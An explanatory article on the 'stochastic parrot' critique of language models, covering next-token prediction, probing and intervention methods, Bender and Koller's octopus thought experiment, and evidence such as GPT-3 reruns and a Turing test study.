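# The stochastic parrot account of language models and how much it explains

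## How does a language model produce text?

"Stochastic parrot" is a critical name for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Bender, Gebru and colleagues coined it in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) for a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training text without reference to what they mean. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a parrot repeats words without understanding them. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about how much of a model's behaviour this description explains. They disagree about both how the systems work and what counts as meaning.

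### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for". A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program picks one of these candidates at random, in proportion to its probability, which is called sampling. The program adds the chosen word to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer version, where "the" might have a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the response. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks something other than the most likely candidate.

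A language model produces text in units called tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words. Words in other languages are often split into smaller pieces. For example, the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers comes to 27 tokens. The examples below use whole words for simplicity.

A model answers questions with the same loop. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", "Charles" is a probable next word, and "Darwin" is probable after "Charles", because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers.

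### A model small enough to work by hand

The simplest language models count words. A bigram model, for instance, looks only at the last word and asks which words followed it in the training text, and how often. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, use a corpus of three sentences:

- I am Sam
- Sam I am
- I do not like green eggs and ham

The probability of a word given the word before it is the count of the pair divided by the count of the first word. "I" occurs three times, and "am" follows it twice, so the probability of "am" after "I" is 2/3. Treating the start and the end of a sentence as if they were words gives the complete model:

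| After | Possible next words |
|---|---|
| start of sentence | I (2/3), Sam (1/3) |
| I | am (2/3), do (1/3) |
| am | Sam (1/2), end of sentence (1/2) |
| Sam | I (1/2), end of sentence (1/2) |
| do, not, like, green, eggs, and | the one word that follows in the corpus (1) |
| ham | end of sentence (1) |

Suppose the first three words the model draws are "Sam", "I" and "do". The table then allows only one continuation, so the sentence is "Sam I do not like green eggs and ham". Its probability is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/18. This sentence is not in the corpus, but it is as likely as "Sam I am", which is in the corpus (1/3 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2, also 1/18). The three corpus sentences have a combined probability of 7/18, so about 61 percent of the sentences the model generates are new.

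The model consists only of counts, and every pair of neighbouring words in its output comes from the corpus, so it is literally stitching text together. Because it can still produce a new sentence, a new sentence alone is not evidence that a system does more than stitch. A reader can also easily take the new sentence as a remark addressed to Sam, although the table contains no information about addressing anyone.

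Jurafsky and Martin also give counts from a larger corpus of 9,332 queries that people put to a restaurant guide for Berkeley, California. "Want" follows 827 of the 2,533 occurrences of "I". The counts reflect some grammar, since a verb usually follows "to", and something about the diners, who asked for Chinese food more often than English food.

A model that predicts each word from only the two before it, using counts from Jane Austen's novels, produces strings such as "cried he, with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed". Each few words fit together, but the whole string doesn't make sense. Using more of the preceding words would help, but longer strings soon become too rare to count. To predict what follows "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" by counting, one would need many copies of that exact string. Jurafsky and Martin note that even the entire web is too small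 to supply good counts for whole sentences, since people keep writing new ones.

### What a neural network does differently

A large language model is a neural network, not a table of counts. The network consists of many small computing units, mostly arranged in successive layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights and passes on a result. The network first turns each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training gives similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts. "Hard" and "difficult" are unrelated entries in a count table, but their embeddings are close together, so most of what the network learns about a hard decision carries over to a difficult one.

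The layers then combine the embeddings of the whole context, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and the last layer outputs the probabilities for the next token. The numbers computed in between are the model's internal activity, or activations. Because the network computes them anew each time, it can make a prediction even for a context that has never occurred before, whereas a bigram table gives a probability of zero to any pair it lacks.

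Informed people disagree about what that activity encodes. The linguist Emily Bender wrote in slides for a lecture (*Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, 2024) that a large language model "learns" only which letters and punctuation are likely to come next. Jurafsky and Martin hold that by learning to predict words, a model acquires knowledge of language, concepts and the world. For example, some arithmetic would help a model predict the word after "The square root of 4 is".

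Training rewards a network for good predictions, however it arrives at them. A network could predict the next line of a story from many shallow associations or from an internal record of which character is in which room. Either would reduce its errors, so training does not determine which one a model uses. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out.

### Pretraining and post-training

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The network makes a prediction at each position, and an algorithm then adjusts its numerical weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

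The resulting model continues text well but follows instructions badly. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a plausible continuation if the text is a list of exercises. Developers therefore train the model further in a stage called post-training, which usually has several parts.

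In instruction tuning, the model trains on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. The task is still next-token prediction, but the model learns to predict only the tokens of the response.

Models can also be trained on human ratings. People, or sometimes another model, compare two responses to the same prompt, and an algorithm makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The preferred response can still be bad or even false. In one published pair about whether ketchup is a smoothie, the preferred answer states that all foods processed and sold in bottles are called smoothies in the United States.

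Reinforcement learning on checked answers uses problems with a clear right answer, mostly in mathematics and other formal subjects. The model writes a solution, a program checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The solution doesn't have to exist in any human text beforehand.

A post-trained model still runs the loop described above, one token at a time, but its weights now depend on what raters preferred and which answers passed the check, as well as on which words tend to follow which. This change affects which models the later arguments apply to. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), the paper behind much of the stochastic parrot account, defines a language model as a system trained only on string prediction. That definition covers pretrained models but not current chatbots. Bender and colleagues dropped the word "only" a year later, and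 by 2024 Bender was describing chatbot output as plausible continuations that are also likely to score well with human raters.

### Form, meaning and intent

Suppose a guest in a kitchen says "It's cold in here", and the host closes the window. Bender and Koller's terms distinguish the parts of this exchange.

The form is the observable part of language, in this case the sounds the guest made. In a text message, it would be the letters on the screen. The conventional meaning is what the English sentence contributes every time it is used, which is that the temperature is low where the speaker is. The communicative intent is what the guest wanted to achieve, which was to get the window closed. Someone inspecting a cold store could use the same words, with the same conventional meaning, but with the intent of reporting that the machinery works.

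Grounding is the connection between words and the things outside language that they are about: between "cold" and cold air, or between "here" and this kitchen. (Researchers who study conversation also use "grounding" for the signals by which two speakers show that they have understood each other, which is another matter.)

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set *M* of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that people can use *e* to convey. They distinguish this from an expression's conventional meaning, *s*, which a language such as English supplies through a set *C* of pairs (*e*, *s*). A speaker with the intent *i* chooses an *e* whose conventional meaning suits the situation. The listener recovers *s* from *e*, then works out *i* from the circumstances and from guesses about the speaker's state of mind. Bender and Koller define understanding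 as getting from *e* to *i*.

The last step takes a good deal of inference. *Language as action*, a University of Edinburgh teaching page, traces it for a question that literally asks whether the hearer is able to close the window. The speaker can presumably see that the hearer is able to, and has no real interest in the hearer's physical abilities. So if the speaker is being cooperative, the question must be a request. People can also perform speech acts without words, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* points out. The guest might have got the same result by shivering and glancing at the window.

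Intent is also separate from truth. The guest may be warm and say "It's cold in here" because they want the window closed to block the noise from the street. The sentence would then be false, but the guest's intent would be the same.

### Reading a model's activity and changing it

Imagine a researcher who wants to know whether a model keeps track of the window in a story. The researcher could run the model on a thousand short stories, record the activations at one layer at the end of each, and label every recording "open" or "closed". A small classifier then trains on the recordings. Such a classifier is a probe. In the simplest version it computes

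ŷ = g(*Wh* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations, *W* and *b* are numbers that the probe learns, and *g* turns the result into a prediction. If the probe is right about stories it has not met before, then information about the window is present in the activity, or at least something that goes along with it.

One weakness is that the "something" a probe detects may just be the word "draught". A flexible probe can also score well partly by memorising its training examples. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a control for this, which is to retrain the probe on randomly labelled examples and measure how much of its accuracy remains. Probes can extract a fair amount of information even from networks with random weights, so a high score needs to be compared with a baseline.

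Even a sound probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, so it could detect information that no later layer uses.

An intervention addresses this directly. The researcher changes the activity and watches whether the output changes as predicted. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe two ways of doing it. One is removal. If the probe has found a direction *w* in the activity that separates open from closed, the researcher subtracts the part of *h* that lies along it:

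*h̃* = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds in two ways. One is to remove the component that represents whether a window is open. If the model then does worse at questions about the window, it was relying on that information. The other is patching, in which the researcher copies the window component from a run on an open-window story into a run on a closed-window story. If the model goes on to describe cold air coming in, it is using the component as the probe suggested. A successful intervention is stronger evidence than a probe because it shows that the model's output depends on the information, not only that an outside observer could read it.

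A high probe score doesn't guarantee that pushing a model's activity along the probe's direction will change its answer. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six models from the Pythia family, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training. From the earliest point, probes separated the cases almost perfectly at every size, scoring at least 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Pushing the activity along the same direction had no clear effect on the answer in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. The effect was harmful in four and helpful in one. Xun used a deliberately simple push at a single site, so other interventions might have succeeded where this one failed.

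Probes can also miss information that affects a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the activity that stood for the objects changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the corresponding parts, but patching them did not change the answer.

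Interventions also have weaknesses. Removing information may leave traces of it behind or damage something else, and patching depends on choosing the right layer and position. A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one because, as Barez and colleagues warn, the model may hold the same information in two places, so removing one copy changes nothing.

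## What does the stochastic parrot account claim?

Bender and colleagues define a stochastic parrot in their 2021 paper, at the end of a passage of about a page under the heading "Coherence in the Eye of the Beholder". They wrote the passage to explain why people take a language model's output for meaningful writing. The definition combines several claims about models and readers, and each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

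### The argument of the passage

Text from counting models soon drifts off topic, but neural models can stay on topic for paragraphs. The paper illustrates this with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Two researchers studying extremism, McGuffie and Newhouse, prompted it for the name of a Russian mercenary group. GPT-3 generated the answer, then further questions and their answers, including a full paragraph on the career of the group's leader.

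Bender and colleagues call such text only "seemingly" coherent. They hold that people make sense of language by recognising the beliefs and intentions of whoever produced it. Two people in conversation share some background, know that they share it, and keep track of each other's state of mind. Readers do much the same with an absent writer. Someone who finds the note "Back by six" on a kitchen table works out who wrote it, which six o'clock the writer meant and where "back" is, although the note contains none of this.

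Bender and colleagues claim that a language model's text is "not grounded in communicative intent", in a model of the world, or in a model of the reader's state of mind. They reason that "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and that the machine is unable to share thoughts. Readers still interpret the text in their usual way, but Bender and colleagues conclude that if one side of an exchange means nothing, the other side's sense of having grasped an implicit meaning is an illusion. They define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning".

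The two reasons are brief for such a broad conclusion. Some of the support comes from an earlier section of the paper, which relies on Bender and Koller's octopus argument that training on form alone gives no access to meaning. In *🎯🦜*, Salvaggio (2026) reads the passage sentence by sentence and raises the easy rebuttal that much of the training data consists of people sharing thoughts with one another. Salvaggio replies on the paper's behalf that the data preserve people's wording but not the intent behind it.

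That reply supports the point about intent. It gives less support to the claim that language models lack a model of the world, because text contains a lot of information about rooms, dates and railway lines whether or not it preserves anyone's intent. Researchers have to find out by experiment what a network builds from that information.

### Five claims and what would test them

The *copying claim* is that a model recombines sequences from its training text according to how often they go together. The bigram model built from "Sam I am" works this way. Long stretches of output that match the training text would support the claim, as would abilities that vanish when the wording becomes unusual. Correct answers would count against it if familiar word patterns favored a wrong answer. New sentences aren't evidence either way, since even the bigram model produces them. If a sequence can be a single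 word, the claim doesn't distinguish models from people, who also recombine familiar words.

The *meaning claim* is that the model works without reference to what words mean. This claim is partly about intent, because understanding, in Bender and Koller's strict sense, means getting from an expression to the speaker's intent. Conventional meaning is easier to test than intent, because a researcher can construct cases where the usual wording suggests one answer and the meaning requires another, and see which answer the model gives.

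Bender and colleagues cite research on BERT, a Google language model that had set records on tests of language understanding. Researchers who altered the test items found that BERT and similar systems were exploiting accidental cues in the wording. That was good evidence about BERT, but it can't settle how current models work. BERT had 340 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

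The *intent claim* is that nobody means anything by the text, because it is produced without communicative intent. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues deny that a system has such intent just because it steers a language model towards a topic or style. They suggest asking whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of the output.

Accountability is a doubtful test of intent, because the two don't always go together. The writer of an anonymous threat intends something, even if nobody can hold them to account. A company could accept full liability for its chatbot's statements without the chatbot intending anything. Better evidence would depend on the theory of intent. If an intent is whatever state leads a system to choose words for their effect on a listener, researchers could look for such a state, but if intent requires a conscious mind, no result about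 a model's choice of words will be enough to establish it.

The *world-model claim* is that the text has no basis in any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. Probes and interventions can provide direct evidence about this claim. If it is about internal representations, a successful intervention on a model's representation of the world would refute it for that model and that task. Repeated failures would support it, though less decisively. The same methods can test whether a model represents what a user already knows and whether its answer depends on that representation.

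Salvaggio has the most trouble accepting the account's claim about the reader, since an industry uses human ratings to adjust models to an imagined reader. But Salvaggio understands being "grounded" in the world in a way that no intervention could refute. A chatbot with access to a live timetable can correctly report that a train has left, but for Salvaggio this changes little, because the state of the train still reaches the model as text. The objection is that the model lacks contact with the world, which could be true even if it kept an accurate internal record of every train.

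The *reader claim* is that the person reading supplies the coherence of the text. Some of the evidence has to come from studying readers. If they find purpose and sense in strings that a simple random process produced, that supports the claim. Coherence that doesn't depend on a sympathetic reader counts against it, as when a computer program written by a model runs. Readers also contribute a good deal to a note like "Back by six", so showing that they contribute something isn't enough. For the coherence to be an illusion, they would have to supply nearly all of it.

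### Why the claims can come apart

A car's navigation device plays recorded phrases such as "turn left", so the copying claim is literally true of it. But which phrase it plays depends on a stored map and the car's position. The world-model claim is therefore false of it, at least as a claim about internal representations. Few people would say that the device wants the driver to turn, so the intent claim still holds. The driver does not supply the meaning of the instruction, because there really is a turning on the left.

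A traveller reading aloud from a phrasebook wants to find the station and knows what a station is, but copies all the words without knowing what they mean individually.

Evidence about one claim therefore doesn't automatically apply to another. Finding a detailed map of a city inside a language model would refute a strong form of the world-model claim, but it wouldn't show whether the model has intent. A convincing argument that chatbots intend nothing would likewise leave open whether they can solve a problem unlike any in their training text.

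### The rest of the paper and the dispute at Google

Most of the paper is about other risks. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for a good design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. They object to training data too large for anyone to document, and describe how models pick up the stereotypes in it. They also warn that readers will take generated text as someone's word when nobody is accountable for it. Fluent mistranslations pose a related danger. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

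The paper became famous before it was published. On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, announced that the company had forced her out. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) gives both sides' accounts. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper didn't meet the company's standard and that Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions. Gebru said she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that by 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against her dismissal. Google later fired her co-author Margaret Mitchell, who is listed on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

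Dean's stated complaint was that the paper ignored recent work on saving energy and reducing bias; it did not concern the parrot passage. The phrase "stochastic parrot" still spread well beyond the field, and the American Dialect Society made it the AI-related word of the year for 2023. The paper had over 8,000 citations by the time Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Unsafe AI for Education*, looked back at its influence.

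### How Bender reads the phrase now

That article is an October 2024 interview with Bender. She now prefers that people think of the verb "to parrot" rather than the bird, because real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives. When an interviewer objected that models produce new text, Bender replied that "stochastic" already allows for this, because the system parrots its training data back according to a probability distribution, not verbatim. This claim about copying is much weaker than the one many critics attack.

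Bender also limits the phrase to language models used to generate text. In late 2020 most language models were components of larger systems. In automatic transcription, for example, one part of the system proposes several possible word sequences and a language model ranks them by how much they resemble its training text, while the information comes from the person speaking. Bender recalls that she and her coauthors felt they were on "thin ice" with the parrot passage, because using models to generate text was still unusual. The 2021 paper's definition refers to language models without qualification, but a later passage supports her reading. Near the end, Bender and colleagues discuss how to limit the harms of models "used as stochastic parrots" while keeping them for speech recognition.

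The phrase therefore never described AI in general. Bender repeated this to IEEE Spectrum in June 2026, according to AInauten's short summary of the interview, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also argues that "artificial intelligence" does not name a coherent set of technologies, because people use the term for protein-structure prediction, Go programs and face matching as well as for language models.

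She also told IEEE Spectrum that the metaphor was not an insult. In the earlier interview she had explained that it merely describes a language model, but is dehumanising when applied to a person, and that part of what the authors mean by the phrase is that a model has no inner life. The 2021 definition does not mention inner life, and none of the five claims implies or depends on its absence. A navigation device has a map even though it presumably has no inner life.

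Bender defended the account on 25 March 2025 in a public debate with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. Bubeck was the lead author of *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, an influential 2023 paper on language models. The question was whether large language models really understand or just mimic their training data. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender argued that models learn only from the form of words, and that a chatbot's output makes sense because its users make sense of it. She asked for extraordinary evidence of understanding, and for access to the data needed to check it.

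Bubeck pointed to how quickly models had progressed from high-school mathematics to problems that no human can solve alone, but he did not think benchmarks could demonstrate understanding. He thought it should be judged by questioning a system at length, and suggested that users ask whether a chatbot had improved their own understanding. He concluded that the answer was both parrot and spark, and that understanding is a continuum.

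The two were largely addressing different claims. Models' progress in mathematics is evidence against the copying claim if the solutions weren't already in the training text, which is why Bender's demand for open data was fair. That progress doesn't show that a model means anything by a proof, and Bender's point about readers doesn't explain how a model arrives at a correct solution.

### "Just a stochastic parrot"

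People often say that a language model is "just" a stochastic parrot, implying that nothing else about it needs explaining. They then conclude that it can't reason or deal with anything new. In her 2024 interview, Bender called one version of this view a caricature and blamed it on people invested in AI who had taken the phrase as an insult to something they identified with.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, describe the phrase as a widespread mental model that people apply even to systems very different from those in the original paper. They turn this popular idea into a testable "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", setting aside what the original authors intended. The hypothesis holds that token co-occurrence (how often tokens appear near one another), surface-level syntax and similar patterns of symbols ultimately explain a model's behaviour.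 On this view, a model may do more than recite, but it can't form abstractions. They tested the hypothesis with instructions for invented languages, where familiar word patterns often lead to the wrong answer.

Zimmerman and colleagues define "pattern" narrowly because, if it could mean a regularity at any level of abstraction, nearly everything a model could do would be pattern matching, and no experiment could count against the hypothesis. They concede that there is no sharp line between superficial and abstract patterns. A result can therefore rule out the most superficial explanations without showing exactly how abstract the model's processing is.

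The strong hypothesis covers the copying claim and much of the meaning claim. Someone could reject it and still agree with Bender about intent and readers, because it doesn't cover either. It is less clear whether Bender and colleagues held the strong hypothesis in 2021. Their word "haphazardly" suggests they did, as does their statement that a large model might "cheat its way through" tests of understanding. But they also thought it worth asking what models such as BERT and GPT-3 learn about linguistic structure, which would be an odd question if they believed these models only track which words occur together.

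| Claim | Strong reading | Modest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Output consists of pieces of training text, joined according to how often they go together. | Output follows probabilities learned from training text and need not repeat it verbatim. |
| Meaning | Nothing in the model's processing depends on what words mean. | Training on form alone leaves out the connection between words and things. |
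| Intent | A language model could never mean anything by its output. | Fluent output is no evidence that anyone intended to say it. |
| World-model | The model has no internal representation of what a text describes or of what its reader thinks. | The model may have such representations, but no contact with the world except through text. |
| Reader | Readers supply all the coherence they find. | Readers tend to see more understanding and intent than there is. |

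## What does the octopus thought experiment show?

The meaning claim rests largely on Bender and Koller's 2020 argument, illustrated with a story about an octopus, that a system can't learn what words mean from the words alone, however much text it sees. They also predicted that such a system would eventually reveal its lack of understanding in conversation, which can be checked against real models.

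### The islanders and the octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands. They type messages to each other on telegraphs that earlier visitors left behind, connected by an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus on the sea floor taps the cable. It can't visit or observe the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns. In time it can predict very accurately how B will reply to anything A sends. It also notices that certain words appear in similar contexts, and perhaps treats them as roughly interchangeable. But it has never seen the things the words refer to, so it couldn't pick a coconut out of a row of objects.

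The octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. This may work as long as A wants small talk. Bender and Koller accept that the octopus could even produce new sentences of the kind B used to send, because such messages are mainly social and only need to be coherent.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed building instructions and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It can only draw on how B answered similarly worded messages, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies all the meaning herself.

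Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus has no idea what she means, and Bender and Koller say that A would then discover the deception if she survived.

### The argument in steps

The argument concerns Bender and Koller's two relations: *M*, between expressions and intents, and *C*, between expressions and conventional meanings. In their account, a conventional meaning must have an interpretation, such as a way of testing whether a sentence is true in a model of the world. Suppose B writes "Your rope is too short" to A. The conventional meaning is true or false depending on A's rope, and B's intent is to get A to use a longer one, but the octopus receives only the sentence.

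The steps are as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A language model, in the strict sense, learns only from expressions.
3. A learner that sees only expressions has too little information to work out what they are related to.
4. Therefore a language model can't learn meaning.
5. To reply suitably in every situation, a speaker has to connect words to the world.
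6. Therefore a language model will fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

The first step depends on a theory of meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes reference, the thing an expression picks out, from what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but they present it differently. If meaning includes sense as well as reference, a model's internal representations could arguably carry part of it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that the octopus story is most convincing to someone who assumes that only a causal or informational link to coconuts could make an internal state be about coconuts. Some philosophers think a matching structure could also make it about coconuts, roughly as a map matches a city.

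Critics attack the third step most. Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), an essay on the dispute, points out that statisticians routinely estimate things they never observe. Suppose someone has only a record of how many ice creams a stranger ate each day. A hidden Markov model, a standard statistical method, could estimate which of two kinds each day was. The two kinds might correspond closely to hot and cold weather, although the record never mentions weather. The method needs some assumptions, such as how many kinds of day there are, and it wouldn't reveal that one kind is *hot*. The formal results on learning from form address whether what it does recover is part of the meaning.

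### Running Java and counting dogs

Helping A takes more than knowing what "bear" means, since someone who has seen many bears may still not know how to fight one with sticks. Bender and Koller therefore give two narrower cases that require less ingenuity from the learner.

Another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments is about Java, a programming language. They define the meaning of a Java program as the function that maps its inputs to its outputs. They imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. Someone then asks the model to run a program. Bender and Koller agree that this test is ridiculous and say that this is their point, because a system that had learned what Java means would be able to run it.

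Bender and Koller acknowledge a flaw in the example near the end of their paper. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, which check whether a function gives the right result, using lines such as `assertEquals(square(4), 16)`. Bender and Koller reply that a learner could use such lines only if a human developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them, which would be a form of partial grounding.

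Michael's argument is stronger. To predict what follows `assertEquals(square(4),` a model has to work out the value of `square(4)`, and nobody needs to tell it that the line is a test. Unit tests are made of characters, so they count as form under Bender and Koller's definition. Either form contains some information about what programs do, or "form alone" has to exclude some of the text. Michael cautions that programmers don't choose their test cases at random, so a model might learn their habits instead of the rules of Java. Later experiments with models trained on programs test this possibility directly.

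In the other case, a model trains on English text and a huge collection of photos, but nothing connects any text to any photo. It then has to answer questions such as "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?"

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) gives some reason to think this is less hopeless than it sounds. The embeddings one model learns from text can line up closely with those another learns from images after a simple linear transformation. If "dog" is nearer to "wolf" than to "teapot" in the text embeddings, something similar tends to hold in the image embeddings. But the usual way to find that transformation uses matching pairs of words and pictures, which the photo case rules out. The alignment suggests that a few pairs could help a lot, though it doesn't show that a model could do without them.

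### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

Philosophers had told similar stories before. In John Searle's Chinese room (1980), a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules in a library of books. The answers are so good that people outside believe someone in the room understands Chinese, but Searle concludes that neither the person nor anything else in the room does.

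Searle assumes the room behaves perfectly, so no conversation could count against his conclusion, whereas Bender and Koller expect the octopus to make mistakes. The octopus also has to work out its own rules from the messages, while whoever wrote the rule books for Searle's room may have known Chinese very well.

Stevan Harnad's example (1990) is closer to the octopus. Someone tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese, so every definition leads only to more Chinese words. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the point, the symbols have to connect at some stage to something outside language, such as perception or dealings with other people. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem.

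### A claim about meaning and a prediction about behaviour

Bender and Koller argue that the octopus will eventually fail because it hasn't learned meaning. Readers often reverse the argument and take the octopus's failure as the reason to conclude that it doesn't understand. Michael quotes a comment Bender made in the online chat at the conference where they presented the paper. She wrote that the point was to show what is missing from the octopus's input, not really whether it could fool A. Koller did predict failure, writing that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" a learner that had seen only form.

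One can accept either conclusion without the other. Searle thought that a system could behave perfectly and understand nothing. Conversely, a learner might grasp some meaning and still fail a conversation test because it reasons badly or knows too little about bears.

The prediction is hard to refute as it stands, because a model that passes one test might still fail a more sensitive one. Michael recalls a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), a set of pronoun puzzles meant to require common sense. When someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of its proposers, what it would mean if a statistical system passed, she answered that "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was". She was right, since researchers later found accidental cues in the puzzles. But someone who gives that answer every time a system passes a test is no longer treating behaviour as evidence.

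In 2018, researchers built translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller write that if such systems ever became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They also suggest another interpretation, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

### What GPT-2 and its successors answered

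Two of Bender and Koller's predictions were specific enough to test. In December 2019 they tried A's plea for help on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from that year. GPT-2's output was "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a more elaborate prompt, in which a man called Robinson asks a survivalist for help, and printed the first five answers. One answer was to punch the bear with a stick, run to the store, wait until the bear had gone and then give her all the sticks.

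Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". Four of its five answers gave a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other was a line of dialogue with no number in it. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

Bender and Koller's forecast about arithmetic failed within months. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020 as a pretrained model with no post-training, so it fitted their strict definition of a language model. Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen ran several of the prompts through it and got correct arithmetic. A single sum might have been in the training text, but Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, cites stronger evidence from Lee and colleagues, who trained small models to add integers. Guerzhoy thinks Bender and Koller underestimated how far a network's built-in biases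 could steer it towards a model of the world behind the data.

The bear example took more effort, and GPT-3 gave reasonable advice "with some cajoling", in Michael's words. He thinks this rather proved Bender and Koller's point. They had wanted to illustrate how B copes with a new situation, and GPT-3 was probably recalling something like the National Park Service's advice on bears. Branwen's *GPT 3* defends the method on the principle that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. This is a good reason to distrust GPT-2's failures, but it helps less in explaining GPT-3's success, because whoever writes a careful prompt may supply some of the ingenuity that the test was meant to measure.

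Another problem is that this tests pretrained models on a task they weren't trained to do, which Michael calls "out-of-task" testing. The octopus practises the task it later performs, answering as B would. GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, and a web page on which Robinson shouts about a bear is more likely to tell a story than to give safety advice. A model could in principle have the right information and still produce the story, because the story is the better prediction.

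Other reruns gave similar results to Branwen's. The LessWrong post *is gpt 3 capable of reasoning* repeated prompts on which GPT-2 had failed to follow simple sequences of events, and GPT-3 handled all of them well. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) tested a newer version on 80 examples and found fewer bizarre answers than in 2020, though errors remained and tended to be subtler. Current chatbots do the sum and give usable advice about the bear without special prompting.

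### A five-minute Turing test

Bender and Koller regard the octopus's deception as only a weak Turing test, because A has no reason to doubt that she is talking to a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the full version, in which the judge knows that one of two conversation partners is a machine. They recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

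Some models received only brief instructions to pass as human, plus background information such as recent news. Others were also told to play a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

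| System | Online participants | Students | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 65% | 45% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 47% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25% | 17% | 21% |

A system that interrogators could not tell from a person would score 50 percent. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly higher in both groups, so interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person.

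The design is also evidence against part of the reader claim. Interrogators presumably read both conversations with the same generosity, so their willingness to find meaning in text can't by itself explain why they chose GPT-4.5 over a person. It may explain some of ELIZA's 23 percent, although Jones and Bergen found that many interrogators chose ELIZA because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

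The study is a fairly easy test of the octopus prediction, though. In 61 percent of games the interrogator made small talk, which Bender and Koller thought the octopus could manage. Only 12 percent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, and none involved improving a catapult, a task they expected the octopus to fail.

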